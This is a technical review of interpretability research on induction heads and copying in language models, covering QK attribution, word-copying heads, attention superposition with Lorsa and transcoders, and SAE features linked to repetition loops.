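$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(\mathbf{v}_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, \mathbf{v}_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}.$$

Here $a_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_s$ are the activation and direction of the source feature, $a_t$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ are those of the target feature, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. If the activations are 2 and 3, a head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. A head with a stronger attention of 0.9 but an OV term of only 0.02 has a loading of about 0.1. Choosing heads by attention alone would therefore pick the wrong one.

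In the "Aunt Sally" text, a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the features that predict "Sally". Their attention scores came from two kinds of interaction, one that responds to any name and one that responds specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Literal induction would match "current token is Aunt" with "previous token was Aunt". Here the information at "Sally" is more abstract, because it describes what kind of name "Sally" is.

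To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings (3% to 10% of all heads) and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed only the QK circuits of those heads, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped performing induction and predicted common names for aunts instead. It still expected an aunt's name but could not find the right one. This is a better test than ordinary steering because it changes only the information that determines where the heads attend. The experiment needed many heads, probably because other heads compensate for those that stop attending to "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

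Kamath and colleagues also asked how "Sally" came to carry the information that "Aunt" preceded it. The edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" mostly connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all of the strong ones passed through the same few heads. These heads do the job of the previous-token head, but their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at the query and features for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. They therefore matched content, whereas the previous-token heads examined by Farrell and by Ge and colleagues relied on position. The two results needn't conflict, because Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, and the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 may use both.

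### Several matches at once

A second prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two feature matches contribute to the attention on the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key, which is literal induction. Independently, "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the query interact with the same kind of feature at the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

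The near-zero cross terms show that these are separate matches. Suppose that each matching pair contributes 4. If the head measured only one quality on each side, such as "a name is needed" and "this is a name", every entry in the table would be a query strength times a key strength. The product of the two cross terms would then be 4 × 4 = 16, so they couldn't both be near zero. Since they are, the table has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues describe even this picture as heavily simplified, and they found several other independent interactions. One was between the query bias and general name features at the key, which means that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

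Several kinds of match can therefore lead an induction head in a large model to attend to the same place. This makes copying more robust, but it also makes any single feature harder to label. Removing the literal match for "Mary" might change little if the match on aunts is enough to find "Sue". The published experiments don't include that test.

The method has some independent support. Kamath and colleagues also studied a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Reducing the "opposite" features at the query made the model predict synonyms of "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined a similar prompt in a model trained further to make its attention sparse, and reports findings that agree with those of Kamath and colleagues. Five pairs of query and key positions in late heads carried 80% of the effect from the "large" features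 to the answer "small". The same analysis of an ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit. But this agreement covers only antonyms, and nobody has repeated the "Aunt Sally" experiment this way.

### How exact must the match be?

In Farrell's Dursley text, head 5.1 gave 0.63 of its attention to "urs", although only "D" matches exactly, since "Mrs" comes before it the first time and "Mr" the second. In Kissane and colleagues' random texts, the same head gave less than 0.3 to the right token after a match of only one token. Perhaps the head treats "Mr" and "Mrs" as a partial match. No experiment has tested this, but other work shows that heads can match more than the current token, and that the match can be inexact.

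Attention to an earlier position also increases with the length of the match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, across all heads, a position received more than twice as much attention when two tokens matched as when one did, and still more when three matched. All 13 heads that the paper singles out showed this pattern, and in some of them attention rose about tenfold from one matching token to two. Even without a longer match available, these heads preferred some earlier occurrences to others, apparently because of the content of those occurrences.

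To match a longer context, the model needs a mark that records more than one earlier token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found heads in the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B that could supply one. Head 13.4 attends to the preceding token, like an ordinary previous-token head, but the researchers could read from its output which longer context a token belonged to, with more than 90% accuracy. When they removed this head, the later induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right context. After "of New", for example, such a head would attend to both "York" and "Jersey" without preferring the one that had followed "of New" earlier.

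Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, report that when the current token has had several successors, the induction heads of the same Qwen model differ in how they attend to those successors, depending on the context.

The rhyming head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 can match words that only sound alike. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In QK attribution, the strongest pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. They also split the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one in the output. The top pair was "current token is a line break" and "say a line break", just as in a literal induction head, so the head copies exactly even though it matches loosely.

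Induction can therefore work on features as well as on tokens. In literal induction, a head attends to the position after an earlier copy of the current token. In the general form, it attends to the position after something that shares a property with the current token. In the rhyming head the property is a sound, and in other heads it may be a meaning or a place in a list, as when the first item of one list matches the first item of another. The rhyming head also performs ordinary induction, for example after a repeated "I'm".

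The answer-selection head copies whatever the model has marked as relevant. In a multiple-choice question, the key feature "correct answer" marks the relevant option, and the query feature "about to give an answer to a multiple-choice question" signals that the marked content is needed. In other kinds of text, different features fill these two roles. Kamath and colleagues tested the multiple-choice case by weakening the "correct answer" features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one, which changed the model's answer.

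This head doesn't need the pattern A B … A. An earlier part of the model marks one option as correct, and the head looks for that mark instead of "previous token was A". It's debatable whether this still counts as induction. The copying step is the same, but a researcher who found the head using repeated random tokens would learn almost nothing about what it usually does.

A token's text may not reveal these marks. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had written the Zambia feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. This head seems to attend to places that don't belong together,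 so it isn't an induction head. But like an induction head, it responds to information that another head has left on a token, which can't be seen from an attention pattern alone.

### Copying tokens and copying words

The rhyming head matches loosely but copies the exact token, while other heads copy something more abstract. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. For example, a model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head would copy these tokens one at a time, in order. A head that copies the whole word should already carry information about "ax" when the model is about to predict "w".

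To test this, the researchers built a prompt in which random tokens followed by "waxwing" occur twice, and recorded each head's output just before the second "waxwing". They inserted that output into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then measured how much it raised the probability of "ax", one token later. To measure ordinary copying, they replaced the word with random tokens and looked at the effect on the next token. As a check, they measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects there were at least three times smaller than with the word, so the heads seem to carry meaningful words and not just several tokens at once.

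In four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, the heads that scored highest for copying words mostly weren't the ones that scored highest for copying tokens. In Llama 2, the two kinds of head also attended to different places. The model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". If the text repeats "the windowpane", then at the second "the" a token-copying head attends to "window", while a word-copying head attends to "ane", where the model has read the whole word.

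The usual two-head circuit can't explain the attention to "ane". A previous-token head would mark "window" as following "the", but "ane" as following "p". Some other part of the model must mark "ane" as the end of the word that followed "the", and the experiments don't identify that part. QK attribution on one of these heads would be a natural way to find it.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. They tested the models on lists of ten words, each followed by a matching list that the model had to continue by translating the words, finding synonyms or antonyms, or copying them exactly. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

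| Task | Without word-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | little change | fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Either set of heads can copy English words, so removing one set makes little difference. Copying nonsense depends on the token-copying heads because nonsense has no meaning to copy. The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but less clear in Pythia when the researchers removed the token-copying heads. The division is also weaker for single-token words, where token-copying heads may help with meaning too.

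When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked Llama 2 to repeat a sentence exactly, the model paraphrased it. The phrase "in many cases" became "many times", and other parts of the sentence changed order. Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These are selected examples, and the researchers picked 32 because it produced this effect without stopping the copying altogether. Still, paraphrase would be expected if the remaining heads carry meaning without exact wording.

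Another experiment supports this. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 word-copying heads while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, so the heads had carried the meaning but not the language.

Loose copying can therefore have two sources. The rhyming head's QK circuit accepts inexact matches, while the OV circuits of word-copying heads carry meanings. The induction score is too low for rhyming and word-copying heads, although some word-copying heads reach up to 0.20 on a version of it. An induction feature for "board" describes the token route. If that feature were removed, a model could still predict "board" in ordinary English by copying the word's meaning, which is another reason to run feature-removal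 tests on random tokens as well as natural text.

### Where QK attribution falls short

QK attribution explains one position's score, but attention also depends on the scores of all other positions. A competing A C elsewhere in the text could halve the attention on B without changing any entry in B's table. Kamath and colleagues can compute a table for every position, including negative contributions, but they still have to find the important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to X if it is present, otherwise to Y" by scoring X higher than Y. They have studied only one pair of positions at a time, which can't reveal such a rule. The absence rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted for first-layer features are of this kind.

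The basic table of features can also miss position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so a dictionary can include these vectors, and Ge and colleagues could trace the previous-token head back to them. Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. This information never enters the residual stream, so it can't appear in the table. Position probably matters for induction. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should usually prefer the most recent one, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how it does so.

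SAE errors also matter more here than in most uses of a dictionary, because a score is a product of two reconstructions. If the features account for 90% of what matters on each side, the pairs of features account for only about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model computes its "correct answer" features. They found contributions from features for 1945 and for the end of the Second World War, but could trace no further because SAE errors obscured the inputs from other positions.

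Even a complete and accurate table describes only one text. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year. On individual examples, the attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cutoff that had not appeared in the attention patterns or the attributions. A claim that an induction head matches rhymes or the names of aunts needs the same kind of test over many inputs.

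Such tests are now easier to run outside Anthropic. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone build attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs list the strongest pairs of query and key features, but they replace the model's attention layers with Lorsa, whose small heads learn their own QK circuits. The pairs therefore explain why a Lorsa head attends to a position. Finding out whether the original model's heads attend there for the same reason requires an experiment on that model.

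## Is a copying feature the work of one head or of several?

A Lorsa head, which is part of a dictionary, sometimes combines the work of two or more of the model's own attention heads. Earlier experiments gave different results on how common such sharing is. In GELU-2L, head 1.6 supplies nearly all of the "board" feature. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from copying "Sally". Kissane and colleagues' automatic search can't show how common sharing is, because it discarded features that several heads share.

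### What attention superposition would look like

Several heads can contribute to one behaviour in different ways. Two heads that copy "board" are redundant if either could do it alone, and specialised if one copies it in prose and the other in code. Attention superposition is the stronger claim that each head mixes several behaviours, and that the model recovers a single behaviour by combining heads so that the other behaviours mostly cancel.

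A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows how this could work. The researchers invented five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and OV circuit $O_i$, and trained a network to fit them into two heads. For each behaviour, the network learned a pair of mixing weights $\mathbf{m}_i$, one per head, and used them to blend both the patterns and the OV circuits. If $X$ holds the residual stream at every position, the two heads together compute

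$$\sum_i \sum_j (\mathbf{m}_i^\top \mathbf{m}_j)\, A_i X O_j.$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the intended behaviours. The others are interference, in which information moves according to one behaviour's pattern but passes through another's OV circuit. For example, three behaviours fit into two heads with the mixing weights (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which give each intended term a weight of 1 and each interference term a weight of −0.5. The toy model ends with a ReLU, which removes negative outputs, so the interference disappears when only one behaviour is active and its information is positive. The researchers generally saw superposition only when the OV circuits were sparse, which makes two behaviours less likely to write to the same output. Real heads have less freedom because their attention weights can't be negative.

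If real models also spread features across heads, a dictionary whose features can draw on several heads should describe a layer with fewer active features than one that ties each feature to a single head. Its features should also be easier to interpret. The hypothesis would lose support if single-head features did equally well, or if heads that seemed to share a feature turned out to be doing different parts of a task.

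In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, small transformers learned rules such as "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information in both cases, so its output can't determine which prediction is right. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers called superposition.

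Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation for a version with two heads. One head attends to the current token and predicts 4 after 1 and 5 after 2, whatever came before. The other attends to the 0 if there is one and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. Together, the heads predict 4 or 5 only if 0 came earlier. Two heads can implement many such rules this way. The researchers were no longer certain that their example was superposition, although models trained on the task don't separate the two roles this cleanly.

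In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe built a task in which two heads have to cooperate more closely. The model sees two signal tokens and must output the answer assigned to that pair. One head attends to 2 if it is present, and otherwise to 3, 4 or 1, in that order. The other has the reverse preferences. Given 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and raises the scores of several answers for pairs that include 3, while the second does the same for 4. Only the answer for the pair (3, 4) gets support from both. In this solution neither head determines the answer alone, which is closer to the hypothesis. However, Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head could also solve the task if it had at least four dimensions. A reader commented on the post that a computation spread over several heads may simply be an algorithm that researchers don't yet understand.

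### Letting each feature choose its heads

Toy models show that attention superposition is possible, not that language models use it. In their preliminary notes, Jermyn and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer model with the multitoken transcoder. Write $f_i(j)$ for the activation that the encoder gives feature $i$ at source position $j$, $\ell_{i,h}$ for the feature's fixed weight on head $h$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its decoder direction. Leaving out the bias terms, the activation that arrives at position $p$ and the predicted output there are

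$$g_i(p) = \sum_{j \le p} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{i,h} A^h_{pj}\Big) f_i(j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_p = \sum_i g_i(p)\, \mathbf{d}_i.$$

For example, in the text A B C D A, a feature might be active with strength 5 on B and have weights of 0.7 for head 1 and 0.3 for head 2. If these heads put 0.8 and 0.6 of their attention from the second A on B, the activation that reaches the second A is 5 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 3.7. The mixture of attention patterns also includes one in which every position attends only to itself, so that a feature can represent purely local computation.

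The weights can be negative. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this is for, but they suggest it might detect changes between neighbouring tokens.

The induction features often had almost identical weights and formed tight clusters. Features for delimiters and for a token's position in its sentence also formed tight clusters. Features with the same weights share an attention pattern and can differ only in what they copy. A cluster of induction features therefore looks like one copying job that had to be split among several features because each can write in only one direction.

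The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law however many clusters the researchers chose. If copying were a distinct kind of job, one might expect a few large clusters for copying and many small ones for fixed phrases. Induction behaviours may instead range from copying very little of the residual stream to copying large parts of it, with no clear boundary.

### The cost of one head per feature

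To measure how much the mixtures matter, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest weight. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token as the original. Its features also looked worse, because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The hypothesis predicts this result, but a feature that can combine heads would probably fit better even without superposition, because it has more freedom. For instance, it could represent two redundant heads with one feature, while the restricted version would need two. The restricted version may also be harder to train, since a feature that settles on the wrong head early might not switch to the right one later. Running the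 same comparison on a model whose heads are known to work separately would show how much of the restricted version's worse fit comes from the method, but the notes don't include such a control.

The comparison also covers every kind of feature. Induction features rely mainly on known induction heads, so their penalty could be much smaller than the average, or just as large if they need two or three of those heads at once.

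Another set of experiments tested whether where a head attends and what it copies belong together. The researchers trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, without information about attention, and then moved its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the single-head transcoder, and they reconstructed the layer about as well or clearly worse, except when very few features were active. This suggests that models don't first form general-purpose features and then send them through whichever head is convenient.

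### Sharing across layers

Superposition could also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues studied the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain the model's clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on both layers together and one on each layer separately. For the same error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that some attention representations span layers.

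However, a joint SAE would also use half as many features if the two layers read much of the same information. At the token "board", the residual stream in both layers contains the token's identity, so both sets of value vectors probably do too. If each layer needs the same 20 features on a token, two separate SAEs use 40 and a joint one uses 20, even if the heads in the two layers work independently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about crosscoder features that are strongly present in most layers, which are consistent with superposition across layers but don't establish it.

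The researchers added the two single-layer errors and divided the sum by √2, which may also favour the joint SAE. If these errors are shares of each layer's variance, and the layers have similar variance, the divisor should be 2, and dividing by √2 overstates the error of the separate SAEs by about 40%. The notes don't define the normalisation, so it's unclear whether this applies. It probably wouldn't explain the whole result, because the joint SAE's error was lower by roughly 0.3 at the same number of active features.

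### What attention-output SAEs add

Jermyn and colleagues also added features from attention-output SAEs, which were broadly interpretable, to attribution graphs. The added features showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information. They found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected. Many of the features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. In "Aunt Sally", for example, a graph connecting a "Sally" feature to a "say Sally" feature already shows that some head copied the name.

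These SAEs also give no fixed answer to whether one head or several produce a feature, because each head's contribution to the feature's activation varies from text to text. Their main advantage over multitoken transcoders is convenience, since researchers can train them on one position at a time instead of on whole texts.

Neither method explains why the heads attend where they do. To explain this, Jermyn and colleagues tried QK diagonalization, which learns query and key features in pairs and lets each query feature interact only with its partner. The sum of these interactions, after a softmax, should reproduce the head's attention pattern. In almost every variant they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. Some of these features matched broader categories than a single token, such as surnames, words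 for directions, or syllables within words that start with C or K. But the reconstructed patterns weren't accurate enough with a reasonable number of active features, and the team suspects that pairs of single directions can't fully describe attention.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Anthropic's more ambitious first approach was to train a new attention layer with many simple heads to reproduce the original layer's output. A penalty on complexity was meant to put each fixed-phrase rule in its own head, but keep an induction behaviour together in one head that matches many tokens and copies many directions. Some of the resulting heads seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy, which the team attributed to problems with training.

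He and colleagues got a similar idea, Lorsa, to work. Its thousands of one-direction heads read the same residual stream as the original attention layer and learn to predict that layer's output. Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa doesn't inherit the original heads' attention patterns, so it can learn a pattern that no original head has.

In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa head in layer 5 performs induction for "you". Its query responds to features for the current token, such as "with", "thank" or "do". Its key responds to features for the same token in the previous position and for "you" as the current token. The head copies mainly from features for "you" and "your", and it raises the logits of several tokens for "you". An ordinary induction head attends to whatever token followed the earlier "thank", but this head's attention also depends on that token being "you". This agrees with Jermyn and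 colleagues' finding that where a feature attends and what it copies are linked.

To find the original heads responsible, He and colleagues projected each original head's output onto the directions of the Lorsa heads. The "you" head was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both perform induction, but in a separate path-patching test, 5.0 contributed 4.00 to induction in general and 5.7 only 0.62. Head 5.7 therefore contributes about as much as 5.0 for this one word, which a ranking of heads by overall induction ability would not show.

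It is less clear how often Lorsa heads draw on several original heads, because the paper gives two figures. The figure in the main text is about 25%. In the appendix, about half of Lorsa heads need only one original head to account for 90% of their output, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the rest need more, so about half draw on several. The 25% may refer only to the heads that need exactly two, or only to those that need three or more. The 90% threshold also affects the count, because a Lorsa head that gets 88% of its output from one original head would count as drawing on at least two.

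The rest of the evidence on quality is mixed. In automated comparisons with SAE features, GPT-4o described each head or feature from the eight texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict activations on four strongly activating texts and four random ones. Nine of the 24 comparisons showed a difference at the 5% level, and the rest were ties. About one would differ by chance, so some of the nine differences are probably real, but they don't clearly favour Lorsa. The test also measures only how well a description predicts activations, not whether the Lorsa head corresponds to a real mechanism. More than half of the Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most features in the attention SAEs that He and colleagues trained for comparison. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as previous-token heads and induction heads do, also failed.

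The conference version of the Lorsa paper (2026) adds a new type, subtoken induction heads, which work on characters instead of whole tokens.

### Is the spreading in the model or in the method?

A dictionary that finds features spread over several heads doesn't prove that the model uses superposition. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) argues more generally that sparse dictionaries can be useful in practice without directly testing the superposition hypothesis. Some of the spreading found with Lorsa could come from Lorsa's design.

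Every 64 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit, so a layer with about 6,000 heads in Pythia-160M has only 96 different attention patterns. He and colleagues did this partly to save parameters, and partly because Lorsa performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. A shared pattern has to suit all 64 heads, so it may blend several original patterns even if each of the 64 jobs belongs to one original head. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sharing makes it doubtful whether Lorsa heads can be understood independently.

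Sharing QK circuits could also hide the spread of a feature across several heads. A group of 64 Lorsa heads with one QK circuit closely resembles an ordinary head, which pushes Lorsa towards reproducing the original heads. Sharing could therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

One of their experiments helps to separate the two. They fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original heads, so that each Lorsa head had to use one original head's attention pattern. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when the circuits started from the original ones and could change, and 11.3% when they started from random values. So Lorsa benefits from patterns that the original heads don't have, but only by about one percentage point of variance explained.

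This looks much smaller than the two- to fourfold penalty that Jermyn and colleagues found, but He and colleagues compared errors at the same number of active heads, while Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active features at the same error. If adding features reduces the error only slowly, a small gap in error can correspond to a large gap in the number of features.

Redundancy could also explain why the "you" head is spread over heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both perform induction, so each may be able to copy "you" alone. Lorsa can keep only 64 heads active per token, so it uses one fewer by merging two original heads that attend to the same place and write the same thing. This explanation requires no mixing or cancelling. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows this kind of overlap in models, where either token-copying or word-copying heads are enough to repeat English words.

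He et al. describe induction as a behaviour that mostly belongs to single heads, and ask why it should differ from behaviours that are spread across heads. This is hard to reconcile with the broader conclusion of *Understanding AI from the Inside* that distributed features are a more natural way to understand induction than individual heads. The best-studied induction features, such as "board", depend mainly on one head. The distributed account better fits the looser matching in large models, where many heads contribute to copying "Sally".

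How many heads share a behaviour also depends on training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the average connection between two features in an attribution graph. For the sentence about the opposite of "large", it needed five heads, while the ordinary model needed more than forty. Many of the heads involved in an ordinary model may therefore take part because nothing in training discouraged it, rather than because the behaviour requires them.

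Reconstruction scores can't distinguish redundancy from superposition, but removing heads could. If heads 5.0 and 5.7 are redundant, removing 5.7 should weaken the copying of "you" and have little other effect beyond disrupting 5.7's other jobs. If they are in superposition, removing 5.7 should also expose unwanted outputs from 5.0 that 5.7 normally cancels. He and colleagues measured each head's effect on induction in general, but not on "you". Luger and colleagues propose a more demanding test for a head with several jobs, which is to split it into heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original. For superposition, the test would have to start from a group of heads, since the behaviours would not be separable within any one of them.

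## Are the same features behind endless repetition?

Copying helps a language model when a text repeats, but a model can also get stuck copying its own output. This is common under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave a small Pythia model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of its continuations fell into a cycle.

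Induction heads are an obvious suspect, because each time around a loop adds another earlier copy for them to attend to. Two research groups have used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind such loops, and both call what they found repetition features. That term can mean three things:

- A detecting feature is active when the current text has occurred before, whatever comes next.
- A predicting feature raises the probability of the token that comes next in the repeat, as the "board" feature does.
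- A loop-inducing feature makes the model repeat itself when a researcher amplifies it. This definition doesn't depend on when the feature is normally active.

One feature could fit all three descriptions, but what activates a feature is a poor predictor of what it does when amplified. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on a month following a day, as in "1st of January". Amplifying it made the model write the digits of years. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features that activate on the same tokens they promote are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant to the goal.

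A model can also loop without copying. Suppose the most likely next token usually leads "period" by 5 in the logits, and amplifying some feature adds 8 to "period" at every position. Greedy decoding would then keep producing "period", even in a model without induction heads.

### Amplifying features until the model loops

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for loop-inducing features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first needed a way to measure repetition, so they turned 1,000 question-and-answer texts into 5,500 repetitive ones. In 4,500 of these, a group of one, two or five tokens starts repeating at some point within the first 140 tokens or so. The other 1,000 each consist of a whole text five times over. They used these texts only to compare measures, and the one that worked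 best was a repeat score based on single tokens:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i:\, f_i > 1} f_i^{\,w}}{\sum_i f_i^{\,w}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times token $i$ occurs in the text, and $w$ is a weight. If $w$ is 1, the score is the share of the text made up of tokens that occur more than once. For example, "the cat saw the dog" scores 2/5, and "the cat the cat the cat" scores 1.

The score ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a loop from a text that reuses a small vocabulary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that these are separate failures. At one steering strength, 30.6% of the outputs triggered a detector for word loops and similar breakdowns, although the vocabulary was 95% as varied as in unsteered text. At another strength, no outputs triggered the detector, but the variety fell to 35% of the unsteered level.

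To choose which layers to search, Yao and colleagues then used eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack". A model that continues this repetition should give "Jack" a higher logit than an alternative such as "Jackson". They measured how much each layer contributes to the gap between the two logits, and chose layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, 22 and 24 of Gemma, and 24 and 29 of Llama. Because the prompts already contain a repetition, this step finds layers that help continue one but doesn't test what starts it.

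For each layer, they took an existing SAE of the residual stream and amplified its features one at a time, at about twice the original activation, while the model answered questions. There were three sets of questions: requests for lists (such as "Name citrus fruits"), academic questions, and everyday questions. They kept each feature whose answers had a repeat score of at least 0.4, a threshold they had set by judging a sample of texts by eye. This left between 10 and 14 features for each layer and question set.

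Finally, they amplified all the selected features in a layer together, or switched them all off by setting their activations close to zero. As a control, they amplified the same number of randomly chosen ordinary features. The table gives the repeat scores for the list questions.

| Model and layer | No change | Ordinary features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features switched off |
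|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On the other two question sets, the models' repetition scores started lower, at 0.15 to 0.25. Amplifying the repetition features raised these scores to 0.39 to 0.58, but switching the features off changed them by at most 0.03. Yao and colleagues conclude that switching the features off helps only where the model already tends to repeat itself.

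### What the controls rule out

Amplifying ordinary features raised the repeat score by at most 0.05 on any question set, which rules out the explanation that any steering of this strength makes these models loop. But the repetition features have a large effect partly because Yao and colleagues selected them for raising the same score.

The selected features also depend heavily on the questions. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the three searches found 31 different features, and 28 of them appeared in only one search. A feature that made the model loop in general should have appeared in all three.

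The features' labels suggest why. Yao and colleagues note that the features found on several question sets mostly concern names, times and mathematics. Others concern craft beer, Wi-Fi or *Game of Thrones*, and none of the labels refers to repeated text. One Gemma feature that came up on all three question sets is labelled "phrases related to durations and periods of time". When this feature was amplified, the model answered a question about physical quantities with a long string of "period", followed by "time", "span" and "duration". This output scored 0.54, and the human judge counted it as repetition. But it looks like ordinary steering towards a topic, pushed so far that only topic words remain. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such token repetition as a common failure when researchers steer strongly with standard SAE features.

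Another of their examples looks more like copying. When they amplified a feature for names mentioned in speech, the model repeated the question word for word, over and over, and the repeat score rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The repeat score doesn't separate these two kinds of output, so the list of repetition features probably includes features that cause each. We can't tell them apart by their labels, because a feature that copies names could easily be labeled "names".

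Switching features off is the more important test because it can show whether the model's own loops depend on them. But Yao and colleagues don't report a control in which they switch off the same number of ordinary features. They do compare their method with sampling, in which the model picks randomly among likely tokens. On the list questions, top-p sampling lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.14 in Gemma, from 0.26 to 0.19 in Llama and from 0.36 to 0.19 in GPT-2 Small. Switching off the features lowered it to 0.13 in all three. These scores are lower than those in the table above, and Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference. So a mild disturbance of any kind may be enough to break many loops.

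One of the paper's examples suggests another reason for the lower scores. When asked for as many names as possible beginning with A, Llama cycled through "Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony, Andrew". With ten name features switched off, it output the three names from the question, "Anna" and a request for more suggestions. The repeat score fell from 0.62 to 0.13, but the model had also nearly stopped listing names. Many of the list questions ask for names, so switching off name features could reduce repetition simply because the model lists fewer names.

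### Starting from real loops

Alibaba's Qwen team took the opposite approach and began with loops that its models had produced on their own. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models. The team compared each repeated token's feature activations at its first and last occurrences. Because the token is the same both times, a difference is more likely to come from the repetition than from the token. The team labeled the features with the largest increases as repetition features.

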